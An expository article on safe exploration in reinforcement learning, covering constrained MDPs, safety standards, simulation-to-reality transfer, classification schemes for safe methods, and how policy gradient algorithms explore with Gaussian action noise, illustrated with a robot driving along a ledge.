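# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and the place of dithering

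## Learning by trial and error, and what makes it unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and observing how much reward follows. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. The method is hazardous because the agent learns that an action is harmful by taking it or a similar one. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error while meeting safety requirements during training as well as afterward.

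*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five research problems concerning accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a response to that paper, defines safe exploration as minimising "undesirable behaviour or harm arising from the learning process".

### A robot on a ledge

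A small wheeled robot has to learn to drive along a stone ledge twenty metres long and one metre wide, with a wall on one side and a drop on the other. Ten times a second, its sensors report the *state*, s (its distance from the edge, heading and speed), and it picks an *action*, a (a steering angle and a motor speed). After each action it receives a *reward*, r, a number the designers use to express the task. Here the reward is the distance gained along the ledge in that tenth of a second. One drive is an *episode*.

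The *policy*, π, is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. It is often a neural network, and it often gives a probability for every possible action, π(a | s), instead of one fixed choice. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most methods discount it, multiplying the reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a metre gained ten seconds into the drive counts for about 37 per cent of a metre gained at once, so a quicker drive earns a higher return. The robot learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return. *Policy gradient methods* do this by estimating which direction of change in the network's parameters would increase the expected return, then adjusting them in that direction.

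Suppose that rubble near the wall slows the wheels, while the stone nearer the edge is smooth. The robot's first successful drives happen to stay close to the wall. If it only repeats what has worked, it will drive slowly through rubble forever, because it learns only from the actions it takes and never tries the smooth stone. To do better, it must sometimes take actions that do not look best on current evidence. Amodei and colleagues call this exploration. Such actions are both useful and dangerous because the agent understands their consequences poorly. A robot that steers away from the wall may reach faster ground or go over the edge. A bad trial in a video game loses some points, but a physical machine can destroy itself, damage property, or get trapped.

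Dithering and deep exploration are two ways for an agent to choose which actions to try, and neither includes any protection for the agent or everyone near it. Dithering, the usual way of exploring in policy gradient methods, randomly perturbs the action the agent would otherwise take, without regard to what the agent is uncertain about. Deep exploration chooses actions for what they make it possible to learn later as well as for what they reveal at once. Amodei and colleagues warned that a coherent but bad plan of this kind could do more harm than random actions.

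Designers can sometimes add the protection by hand. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter whose software overrides the policy and makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. An agent that runs a power grid can probably fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

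Protections also do not help if people neglect them. Makers of self-driving cars refine their software with data from vehicles already on the road, so part of the learning takes place among the public. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* discusses two accidents with such vehicles. In its findings on probable cause for both, the US National Transportation Safety Board focused more on inadequate safety measures than on the technical failures. The formal definitions below concern the learning algorithm and do not cover human neglect of safety measures.

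### Reward, cost and budget

The simplest way to keep the robot from the edge is to subtract points for going near it. But the penalty competes with the reward, so if each step near the edge loses three points and the extra speed gains four, the robot will stay near the edge. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried such penalties on a humanoid robot learning to squat. With the right weight, the penalty did about as well as their own method, which treats safety as a separate constraint. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. In a second task, a drone avoiding obstacles, larger penalties made training unstable.

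The common alternative keeps two separate accounts. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is a decision problem with a reward to maximise and a cost that must stay within a budget:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, that is, the average over all the drives that the policy might produce:

J_r(π) = E[r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + …].

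The average is over the starting state and the randomness in both the policy's choices and the world's response. J_c(π) is the same sum with a cost c(s, a) in place of the reward, and d is the budget. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

On the ledge, suppose the cost is 1 for every step in which a wheel is within ten centimetres of the edge, and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, a budget of d = 2 allows an average of two such steps per drive, or a fifth of a second in total. Driving faster does not raise this limit. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for separating cost from reward, since the agent then cannot trade harm for reward.

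### Four standards of safety

The inequality J_c(π) ≤ d does not specify which policies must satisfy it. On the mildest reading, only the final policy must. The robot may go over the edge hundreds of times in training, so long as the final policy keeps within two steps per drive on average. Several well-known algorithms for CMDPs offer little more than this. According to Mestres and colleagues, these algorithms generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning, and their guarantees about the end result rest on restrictive assumptions.

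A stricter standard requires the average cost to stay within budget in every training episode. If π_n is the policy that the robot follows in episode n, then J_c(π_n) ≤ d must hold for every n from 1 to N, where N is the number of episodes. For Wendl and colleagues, the crux of safe exploration is that the robot may drive slowly while it is still learning but may not follow an unsafe policy.

Policies with the same average number of unsafe steps can still differ greatly in how often they enter the unsafe area. One policy might enter the ten-centimetre strip for two steps in every drive. Another might avoid it for ninety-nine drives out of a hundred and spend two hundred steps in it on the remaining one. Both average two steps per drive, but the chance of entering the strip at all is 100 per cent under the first and 1 per cent under the second. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint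 Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat a limit on that chance as a separate formulation that is hard to solve directly. They also note that the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 steps per drive therefore caps the chance at 1 per cent, though it also rules out some policies that would have met the cap. Mestres and colleagues took a similar approach in their experiments because learning tended to stall when they constrained the probability itself.

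Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, have in mind a rover on Mars, where one violation may be enough to cause damage. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ, the robot never enters the strip, during training or after it. Because this probability covers the whole run, δ = 0.01 is much stricter than a 1 per cent chance of an entry in each drive, which over 500 independent drives gives a 99 per cent chance of at least one entry. If a hundred robots learned on a hundred ledges with δ = 0.01 for the whole run, at most one, on average, would touch the strip.

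The strictest standard is that no step is unsafe. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as settings where researchers have asked for this. The ledge robot can meet the standard if its designers know a firm limit on how far the wheels can slip in a tenth of a second, and the robot always leaves at least that much room. It can't meet the standard if a gust of wind of unknown strength could also push it. In practice, engineers mix the levels. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) observes that limits on commands are typically hard, while limits on the state may be soft. For the robot, this would mean that the motor current never exceeds its rating, while training only encourages the robot to keep its distance from the edge.

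### Recoverable and irreversible mistakes

Which standard is worth its drawbacks depends largely on whether the robot can recover from a mistake. It can recover from putting a wheel in the strip by steering back, but once it has gone over the edge, no sequence of steering commands will bring it back up.

Much of the theory of exploration assumes *ergodicity*, which means that from any state the agent can eventually reach any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) drew attention to this assumption in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. If it holds, the agent can seek out whichever states it has visited least, because it can always come back. It does not hold for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. They argued that most physical systems would break before this kind of exploration had got very far.

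The budget in a CMDP does not capture the difference by itself. If only steps in the strip incur a cost, a robot that drives off the ledge in its first second stays within budget, because the fall ends the episode after a cost of only one or two. The designers have to give the fall its own cost or its own constraint.

Moldovan and Abbeel instead define safety by whether the robot can return to a chosen home state, such as the start of the ledge beside the wall. A policy is safe at a given level, say 0.99, if the robot can still get home with at least that probability when the experiment stops at a random moment. They add that requiring certainty would be too strict for most environments, since there is nearly always a tiny chance that a run of bad luck will break the machine.

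Under this definition, safety is a property of whole policies, not of places. Suppose each crossing of a slippery patch carries a 1 per cent risk of a fall. A policy that crosses it once has a 99 per cent chance of getting the robot home, while one that crosses it fifty times has about a 60 per cent chance. The definition also requires the robot to know a way back, not just that one exists. If the return path forks, with one branch leading home and the other to a drop, and the robot has no idea which is which, the outing is unsafe at any required safety level above one half. Even deciding whether a safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check.

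### Training in a simulator

If the falls happen in simulation, nothing breaks. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives this as one of two reasons for training in simulation; the other is that simulated experience is often far cheaper and faster to collect. In *Into My Arms*, for example, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. With a baseline reward for bringing the patient closer to the chair by any means, one training run produced a policy that carried the simulated patient upside down by the ankles, and two others produced policies that threw the patient into the air.

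In a simulator, then, the mildest standard is enough, and only the final policy has to be safe. But it has to be safe in the real world, where it did not train. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) starts from the point that no simulator is perfect. Wheeled robots meet debris and changes in friction that simulators ignore or reduce to simple random noise, and a policy can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. If the simulated ledge has too much grip, the robot will learn to cross the smooth stone at full speed close to the edge, and it will slide off the first time the stone is dusty. For example, Miller and colleagues simulated a wheelchair that could not move, which hid contact forces large enough to tip a real one. They had to remove those forces before the lift would work with a medical mannequin.

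As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, measured the effect on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. They used domain randomisation, a standard remedy in which the simulator varies its physical parameters so that the policy learns to cope with many possible worlds. The policies kept within their cost limits in simulation. On the real machines, in five trials with the car and ten with the walking robot, they broke those limits by a wide margin. A bound from the same work shows how this can happen:

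real cost ≤ simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average simulator error.

The error is the mismatch between simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy visits, and L measures how sharply future cost changes with the state. At γ = 0.99, γ / (1 − γ) equals 99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large overrun. As and colleagues therefore added a penalty when the policy entered situations where different versions of the simulator gave different predictions, and the resulting policies stayed within the limits on both machines.

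A robot can do worse at its task in reality than in simulation without becoming less safe. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot reached its goal in 98.3 per cent of simulated runs and 90.0 per cent of 500 real ones, but its safety rate was almost the same (99.1 and 99.2 per cent). This is probably partly because the training constrained the worst outcomes instead of the average, and partly because the laboratory matched the simulated layout.

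Another way around the problem is to test each new policy against real data before it acts. Tangri and Calliess record real runs of an older policy that is already safe, then reweight them by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. This gives an estimate of how safe the new policy would be in the real world. If the simulator is poor, the test needs more data, but its guarantee is no weaker. The method requires a safe older policy to start from, and the new policy must not differ from it too much. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, and suggested that agents learn about danger in simulation first, then explore more cautiously in the real world.

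## How methods for safe exploration are classified

The designers of the ledge robot can make its real-world trials safer by changing what the robot tries to achieve or how it picks the actions it tries. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) used this distinction to sort the field's methods when there was no established classification, and later surveys often start from its scheme.

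### Changing what the agent optimises

An ordinary agent maximises the expected return, E(R). Two policies can have the same expected return even if one occasionally ends in disaster. García and Fernández describe four groups of alternative objectives.

The *worst-case criterion* ranks each policy by the lowest return it could ever produce:

maximise over π the value of min R(w), where w ranges over every drive possible under π.

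Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out the problem with maximising average return and proposed the worst-case criterion instead. In Heger's example, which García and Fernández reproduce, an agent in a world of three states can follow policy π or policy μ. Policy π has an expected return of 311 + 2γ, but its return can be as low as 44 + 2γ. Policy μ always returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises expected return follows π, gaining one point on average but risking a return 266 points lower than μ's. Under the worst-case criterion, the agent follows μ.

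Heger also gave a learning rule for this criterion, called Q̂-learning. For every state and action, the agent stores an estimate Q̂(s, a) of the worst return that can follow. After a step that yields reward r and leads to state s′, it replaces the estimate with

min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The estimate can fall but never rise. If one freak gust pushes the robot to the edge, the steering angle it was using at the time keeps its low value for good. García and Fernández report a test of Q̂-learning in a simulated cliff world with random events, where its extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, likewise call the worst-case approach "typically too restrictive". And although the rule is so pessimistic, it doesn't protect the robot from the first gust,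 because the estimate falls only after something bad has happened.

Another version of the worst case concerns the agent's ignorance of the world rather than bad luck. The agent considers a set P of possible models of its surroundings and maximises its expected return under the least favourable one. For the ledge robot, P might hold a model for each value of the stone's grip that fits the data so far. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to safety constraints. Because checking every model in such a set is intractable, they draw a finite number of models and require the policy to meet the constraints in all of them. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability.

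The *risk-sensitive criterion* subtracts a measure of risk, ω, from the average:

maximise E(R) − βω,

where a larger β makes the agent more cautious. Many researchers have used the variance of the return for ω. An older version passes the return through an exponential function, which for mild degrees of caution also amounts to penalising variance. Mihatsch and Neuneier noted that it suggested no obvious algorithm for an agent without a model of its world.

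Variance can be a poor measure of danger. García and Fernández show this with a grid world devised by Geibel and Wysotzki, in which an agent moves one square at a time and slips in a wrong direction 21 per cent of the time. Reaching a goal earns 1, while entering an error state earns nothing and ends the episode. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no more variance than one that heads for the goals, so a variance penalty doesn't discourage it. The worst-case criterion doesn't either, since every policy has the same worst outcome. Geibel and Wysotzki instead used the probability of ending in an error state for ω. That measure identifies the dangerous policies, but the agent has to enter error states repeatedly to learn the probability.

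The *constrained criterion* keeps the average return as the objective and limits which policies the agent may choose:

maximise E(R) subject to h_i ≤ α_i for each constraint i,

where h_i is the quantity to limit and α_i its limit. The CMDP is the standard case, and Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the robot can get home is another. Designers who already have a decent policy can also require that the expected return never fall below some minimum while the agent looks for a better one. One system of this kind went into service at the New York State tax department, where it planned debt collection under legal, business and staffing limits. The constrained criterion has since become the usual one, according to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*.

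García and Fernández put the remaining criteria, mostly from finance, in a separate group. One is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation, E(R)/√Var(R). In a portfolio problem where one asset carried a risk of default, an agent that maximised this ratio almost never bought that asset. They took this extreme caution as a reason not to use the ratio.

### Changing how the agent explores

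The other branch of the 2015 scheme keeps the objective unchanged but alters which actions the agent tries. Most of its methods use outside knowledge. García and Fernández argue that high-risk tasks require such knowledge, because an agent that explores at random has to enter a bad state before it can label it as bad.

Designers can give the agent knowledge at the start. The winners of a 2009 helicopter-control competition began with neural networks that copied the policies of error-free teachers, then let an evolutionary algorithm make only slight changes to the networks. Starting this way reduces early crashes, but later exploration can still take the agent into states that the initial knowledge does not cover.

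An agent can also learn from a teacher's demonstrations instead of exploring at random. In some work on helicopters, a teacher flies the helicopter, a program fits a model of its dynamics to the recorded flights, and a learning algorithm uses the model to find a policy before anyone tests that policy in the air. The demonstrations also limit the policy, because the agent has no guidance in situations the teacher never showed.

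A teacher can also advise the agent while it learns. Rosenstein and Barto blend two actions:

a = k a_E + (1 − k) a_T, with a_E = a_A + N(0, σ).

Here a_T is the teacher's action, a_A is the action the agent's own policy would take, and N(0, σ) is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The weight k sets how much control the agent has, from none at 0 to full at 1. The term a_E is plain dithering. Because k multiplies it, the noise that reaches the wheels has a standard deviation of kσ. With k = 0.25, steering noise with a standard deviation of 8 degrees is reduced to 2 degrees, and the teacher's action has a weight of 0.75 in the command.

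*Risk-directed exploration* needs no teacher. The agent learns a measure of risk from its own experience and uses it when choosing actions. Gehring and Precup's version picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w C(s, a),

where Q is the estimated return and w is a weight. C stands for controllability, and it settles at minus the average size of the agent's prediction errors after that action. If dusty stone keeps surprising the robot, C falls there and the robot turns to ground where it can predict what will happen. But it must already have been surprised several times, so the method gives little protection in the first drives.

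García and Fernández acknowledge that the two branches overlap. An agent with a different objective tries different actions, so changing the criterion also changes exploration. By convention, they place a method in the exploration branch only if it leaves the objective unchanged. Constrained methods are an awkward case because they still maximise the average return, but García and Fernández count the added constraints as a change of criterion. If Gehring and Precup had imposed a minimum on controllability instead of adding it to the estimated return, their method would have belonged to the criterion branch. It would also have behaved differently, because a constraint rules out choices that a bonus only makes less attractive.

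The two branches also differ in when they protect the agent. Most methods with a worst-case or risk-sensitive criterion are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training, but allow accidents during it. The methods relevant to safe exploration in the strict sense are therefore the constrained ones and those that change exploration directly.

### Classifications since 2015

Later surveys have divided parts of this scheme more finely or sorted methods by how much they guarantee. Wachi and colleagues cover only constrained methods and distinguish seven forms of constraint. Three limit an expected value, one limits the chance of ever entering an unsafe state, and three must hold with certainty.

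They also show that some of these forms are special cases of others. Suppose the robot may spend at most two steps in the ten-centimetre strip on every drive, not just on average. Let η be the remaining budget, which starts at 2 and, ignoring discounting, drops by the cost of each step. Keeping the total within budget is then the same as never taking a step that costs more than the current η. After two steps in the strip, η is 0 and the robot must stay out of the strip for the rest of the drive. An algorithm that can handle a changing per-step limit can therefore handle a total budget too. Wachi and colleagues consider per-step limits easier to work with, both in theory and in practice.

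Kushwaha and colleagues include two further kinds of constraint. One limits a *risk measure*, such as the average cost over the worst 1 per cent of drives. This measure distinguishes between the previous section's two policies, which both averaged two unsafe steps per drive. It is 2 for the policy that spends two steps in the strip on every drive and 200 for the one that spends two hundred steps there on one drive in a hundred. The other kind is a rule written in formal logic, for instance that the robot must never enter the strip unless rubble blocks the rest of the ledge.

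Surveys also sort algorithms by when they are safe, but their labels sometimes differ. Wachi and colleagues list OPDOP, an algorithm for CMDPs, as safe only once learning has converged, while Wendl and colleagues place it among methods that guarantee safety throughout learning. Wachi and colleagues' label fits better, because OPDOP's guarantee limits total violations during training but doesn't rule them out. Papers also disagree about constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update may move the policy. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) credits CPO with a safety guarantee at every update, while Wachi and colleagues credit it with none, probably because the guarantee applies to an exact update, which working software only approximates.

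Wendl and colleagues divide the field into methods with proofs of safety and methods that scale to complex tasks. *SMC-ES* (2026) makes nearly the same division, between analytical methods that derive rigorous certificates and learning-based methods that favour performance. Methods with proofs tend to need heavy computation, which restricts many of them to small problems. Wendl and colleagues remark that scalable methods built on constrained optimisation "often overlook the exploration aspect", meaning the question of which data the agent would learn most from. These methods often keep whatever random noise their underlying algorithms already used.

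Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the strength of the guarantee. Methods with soft constraints let the agent try anything and teach it to be safer over time. Probabilistic methods occasionally miss an unsafe action. Provably safe methods let through only actions that a model of the system has verified, and the model has to allow for every error and disturbance that could matter. Krasowski and colleagues then sort the provably safe methods by how they deal with unsafe actions:

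- *Action replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a verified one, such as a random safe action or an emergency manoeuvre.
- *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.
- *Action masking* lets the agent choose only among safe actions in the first place.

The choice of method affects what the agent learns about. Suppose random noise often makes the ledge robot propose steering too far towards the drop. Projection will make it try the sharpest permitted angle repeatedly, while random replacement will spread those trials evenly over all the safe angles. The form of masking that Krasowski and colleagues propose compresses the full range of proposals into the safe range and otherwise leaves the pattern of exploration unchanged.

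### Where dithering belongs

Dithering is not a safety method in any of these schemes. In the 2015 classification, it is part of the default that methods in the exploration branch modify. García and Fernández describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". They warn that ε-greedy exploration in particular, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, could constantly crash a helicopter.

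Safe methods can include dithering, though. García and Fernández's own algorithm, PI-SRL, adds a little Gaussian noise to the agent's actions in familiar states and hands control to a teacher in unfamiliar ones. A state counts as familiar if it lies within a set distance of one that the agent has already visited safely. Any safety comes from the teacher and the distance rule, while the noise only varies the agent's actions. García and Fernández concede that if the teacher takes over only after the agent has crossed the threshold, it may be too late to prevent damage.

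More purposeful exploration is not safer by itself. The R-max algorithm assumes that unknown states give the maximum possible reward, so the agent heads straight for them. García and Fernández consider this potentially unsafe, since unknown states are often where the danger lies. Moldovan and Abbeel used an adapted version of R-max to guide exploration, but for safety they allowed only policies that preserved the agent's ability to return to where it started.

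Research on exploration in general has separate classifications, which leave safety out. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeats Thrun's 1992 distinction between undirected methods, which pick exploratory actions at random, and directed methods, which use what the agent has learned to seek out informative actions. Dithering is undirected. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), by Osband and colleagues, calls dithering the most widely used exploration method and contrasts it with two directed kinds, deep exploration and *myopic exploration*, in which the agent values an action only for the information it gives immediately. An earlier paper, *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), says that for exploration to be provably efficient, the agent must aim for informative states and actions and keep to that aim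 over many steps. Dithering meets neither requirement, and myopic exploration meets only the first.

The table below groups methods by these ways of seeking information and by four answers to what provides safety. The column without protection includes least-squares value iteration (LSVI), which estimates future returns from past data and, in its usual form, explores by occasionally taking random actions. Its randomised version, RLSVI, explores deeply by randomising the estimates. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules come from bandit problems, in which a choice does not affect later situations, so there are no later steps to plan for.

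Some methods change the criterion the agent optimizes. CPO improves a noisy policy subject to a cost budget, and OPDOP combines such a budget with optimism about what the agent has not yet tried. Other methods use a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. SafeLayer projects the action onto the set of actions it predicts to be safe, while SOOPER, from Wendl and colleagues, switches to an older, cautious policy when the predicted cost gets too high.

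A *safe set* contains the states or policies that current data certify as safe. It usually grows from a *safe seed*, a starting point that the designers already know to be safe. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, give a common rule for enlarging it. An untested setting x counts as safe if some setting x′ already in the set satisfies

l(x′) − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h,

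where l(x′) is the lowest plausible safety value at x′, d is the distance between the two settings, L is the fastest rate at which safety can change, and h is the required minimum. Suppose the robot keeps at least 30 centimetres from the edge at 1 metre per second, and each extra metre per second can cost it at most 50 centimetres of that margin. If it must keep 10 centimetres, every speed from 1 up to 1.4 metres per second counts as safe. SAL, a safe active-learning algorithm, tests whichever setting it is most uncertain about among those it rates as safe. ActSafe explores more deeply while keeping to policies it can certify. PI-SRL belongs in this column only loosely, because being near a safe state is weak evidence of safety. SOOPER could also go here, since its set of safe policies grows as it learns.

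| How the agent seeks information | No protection | Changed criterion | Safety filter | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dithering | LSVI with random actions | CPO | SafeLayer | PI-SRL |
| Myopic exploration | UCB | – | – | SAL |
| Deep exploration | RLSVI | OPDOP | SOOPER | ActSafe |

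## How policy gradient methods explore by perturbing the mean action

The ledge robot can steer at any angle, so it can't test every action in turn. Policy gradient methods for continuous actions usually start from one preferred action in each state and vary it at random. The policy network outputs this preferred action, the mean action μ(s), and the robot takes

a = μ(s) + σε,

where ε is a fresh random number at each step, normally distributed (Gaussian) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise scale σ sets the size of the perturbation. With a mean steering angle of 3 degrees and σ = 2 degrees, about two thirds of the robot's commands fall between 1 and 5 degrees. If an action has several components, such as steering and motor speed, each usually gets its own independent noise. Such noise is dithering, because it ignores which angles the robot has already tried.

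### From random perturbations to a gradient

The robot has to work out from its rewards which way to move μ. Take a problem with a single step, in which the robot picks a steering command a, receives a reward R(a), and stops. Its expected return is

J = ∫ R(a) π(a) da,

where π(a) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot doesn't know the function R, so it can't differentiate it. But only π depends on the network's parameters, and the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns the derivative of J into an average over the actions that the robot takes anyway:

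∇J = ∫ R(a) ∇π(a) da = ∫ R(a) π(a) ∇log π(a) da = E[R(a) ∇log π(a)].

The term ∇log π(a) is the *score*. For a Gaussian, log π(a) equals −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a term that does not contain μ, so

∇J = E[ R(a) · (a − μ)/σ² · ∇μ ].

Here ∇μ is the change in the mean action per unit change in each parameter. The robot multiplies each reward by the perturbation that preceded it, divides by σ², and averages. If perturbations to the left tend to bring more reward than those to the right, μ moves left. REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses this estimate.

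Suppose the reward is R(a) = −(a − 1)², so that the best command is 1. The robot currently has μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, and μ is itself the only parameter, so ∇μ = 1. Two trials might go as follows:

| Action a | Reward R(a) | (a − μ)/σ² | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | −2.25 | −2 | 4.5 |

The average of the two estimates is 2. The expected reward is −(μ − 1)² − σ², whose slope at μ = 0 is also 2. With a step size of 0.1, the robot would move its mean action from 0 to 0.2.

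The match is exact only because both actions lie one standard deviation from the mean. Two actions a distance d on either side of the mean would give an average estimate of 2d²/σ². Over many trials d² averages σ², so the estimates still average 2.

The estimate from the better action, 0.5, points away from that action. Because all the rewards here are negative, every trial moves μ away from the action the robot took, and the worse action moves it further. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, b, from every reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the score has a mean of zero. With b = −1.25, the expected reward of the current policy, both trials give an estimate of exactly 2.

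For a drive with many steps, REINFORCE adds up the scores of all the actions and multiplies the sum by the whole drive's return minus the baseline. Later actions therefore get credit or blame for earlier rewards. GPOMDP, a refinement, multiplies each reward only by the scores of the actions up to that point. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) note in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* that GPOMDP's estimates typically vary less.

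### What the noise does and what it costs

The noise makes the robot try commands other than the mean action, which is how it finds better ones. It also lets the algorithm estimate the gradient. With σ = 0, the robot would take the same action every time it was in a given state, and the reward for a single action contains no information about whether steering slightly more would have earned more or less.

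Noise lowers the expected return. In the example, the expected reward is −(μ − 1)² − σ², so even a robot with the best mean action, μ = 1, loses an average of σ² per trial, or 0.25 when σ = 0.5.

Reducing σ lowers this loss but makes the gradient estimate less reliable, because the robot has to detect smaller differences in reward and then divide by a smaller number. Without a baseline, a single estimate at μ = 0 has a variance of

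15σ² + 14 + 1/σ².

The variance of the gradient estimate from a single trial is about 22 at σ = 0.5 and about 10,000 at σ = 0.01. To reduce the typical error of the average to 0.2, a tenth of the true gradient, the robot needs about 540 trials at σ = 0.5 and about 250,000 at σ = 0.01. Papini and colleagues prove that if rewards are bounded and the policy is Gaussian with a mean linear in features of the state, the variance of the REINFORCE estimate is at most proportional to 1/σ². *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) derives a bound with the same scaling for general nonlinear systems.

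Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, write that training becomes more random as σ increases, which seems to contradict these bounds. The example shows how both can be true. The 1/σ² term dominates when σ is small, but the 15σ² term dominates when σ is large, because the reward falls without limit as the robot strays further from the best command. The variance is lowest near σ = 0.5. A bound that assumes limited rewards omits the effect of the 15σ² term.

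A baseline helps less on a real ledge than in the example, where subtracting the expected reward removes the 1/σ² term only because the reward depends on the action alone. On a real ledge, gusts of wind and noise in later actions also change the return. If they add variance v to the return, the variance of the gradient estimate gains a term v/σ², which no fixed baseline can remove.

The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Near the best policy, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in its estimate remains, so the updates become mostly noise. In one experiment on a quadratic system in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio*, the policy improved and then collapsed. Averaging over more trials per update only delayed the collapse, whereas using the exact gradient prevented it.

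### How the main algorithms set the noise

In REINFORCE, designers can fix σ or let the algorithm learn it along with μ. The score for σ is

((a − μ)² − σ²)/σ³,

which is positive for actions more than one standard deviation from the mean and negative for actions closer to it. If the distant actions earn more than the nearby ones, σ grows. Otherwise it shrinks. *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (2018) describes learning the variance as common practice.

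A learned σ can shrink too early. In the steering example, the true gradient for σ is −2σ whatever the value of μ, so the noise starts to fade while the mean action is still far from the best one. This does no harm if the reward has a single peak, but if it has several, the robot may settle on a poor one. More generally, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* explains that maximising expected return gradually shifts probability towards the actions that currently look best, so exploration usually declines.

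Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much each update can change the policy. Like REINFORCE, it explores by sampling actions from the policy. For continuous actions, the policy is usually a Gaussian whose standard deviation σ is usually learned.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) works differently. It trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate Q(s, a), the return that follows from taking action a in state s. It then moves the mean action in whichever direction increases the critic's estimate:

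∇J = E[ ∇μ(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a) ], with the slope of Q taken at a = μ(s).

If the critic had learned the reward −(a − 1)² perfectly, its slope at a = 0 would be 2, and the robot could compute the gradient without trying random actions. The gradient formula no longer uses noise, but the critic can learn the slope only from data on different actions, so DDPG adds noise to μ(s) while it collects data. The noise also helps DDPG find better actions.

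DDPG therefore can't learn σ, as *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) points out, so its users have to choose a value. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) reports that a common choice is 0.1 when actions range from −1 to 1. If the ledge robot can steer up to 30 degrees either way, a σ of 0.1 is 3 degrees. The original DDPG used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which each perturbation resembles the one before. TD3, a successor that uses two critics to avoid overestimating returns, adds independent Gaussian noise instead.

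A critic can also reduce the variance of the gradient estimate without making the policy deterministic. In *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2018) average the critic's estimates over all the actions the policy might take, whereas REINFORCE uses only the action taken. They prove that this lowers the variance if the algorithm can compute the average exactly.

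Soft actor-critic (SAC) maximises the return plus a weighted bonus for the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its actions are. It adjusts the weight to keep the average entropy near a target, usually minus the number of action components, or −2 for a robot that controls steering and speed. A one-component Gaussian with standard deviation σ has entropy log(σ√(2πe)). If we ignore the function that SAC uses to squeeze actions into their permitted range, a target of −1 per component therefore corresponds to σ ≈ 0.09 on the scale from −1 to 1. Because the target is an average, the policy can be noisier in some states than in others.

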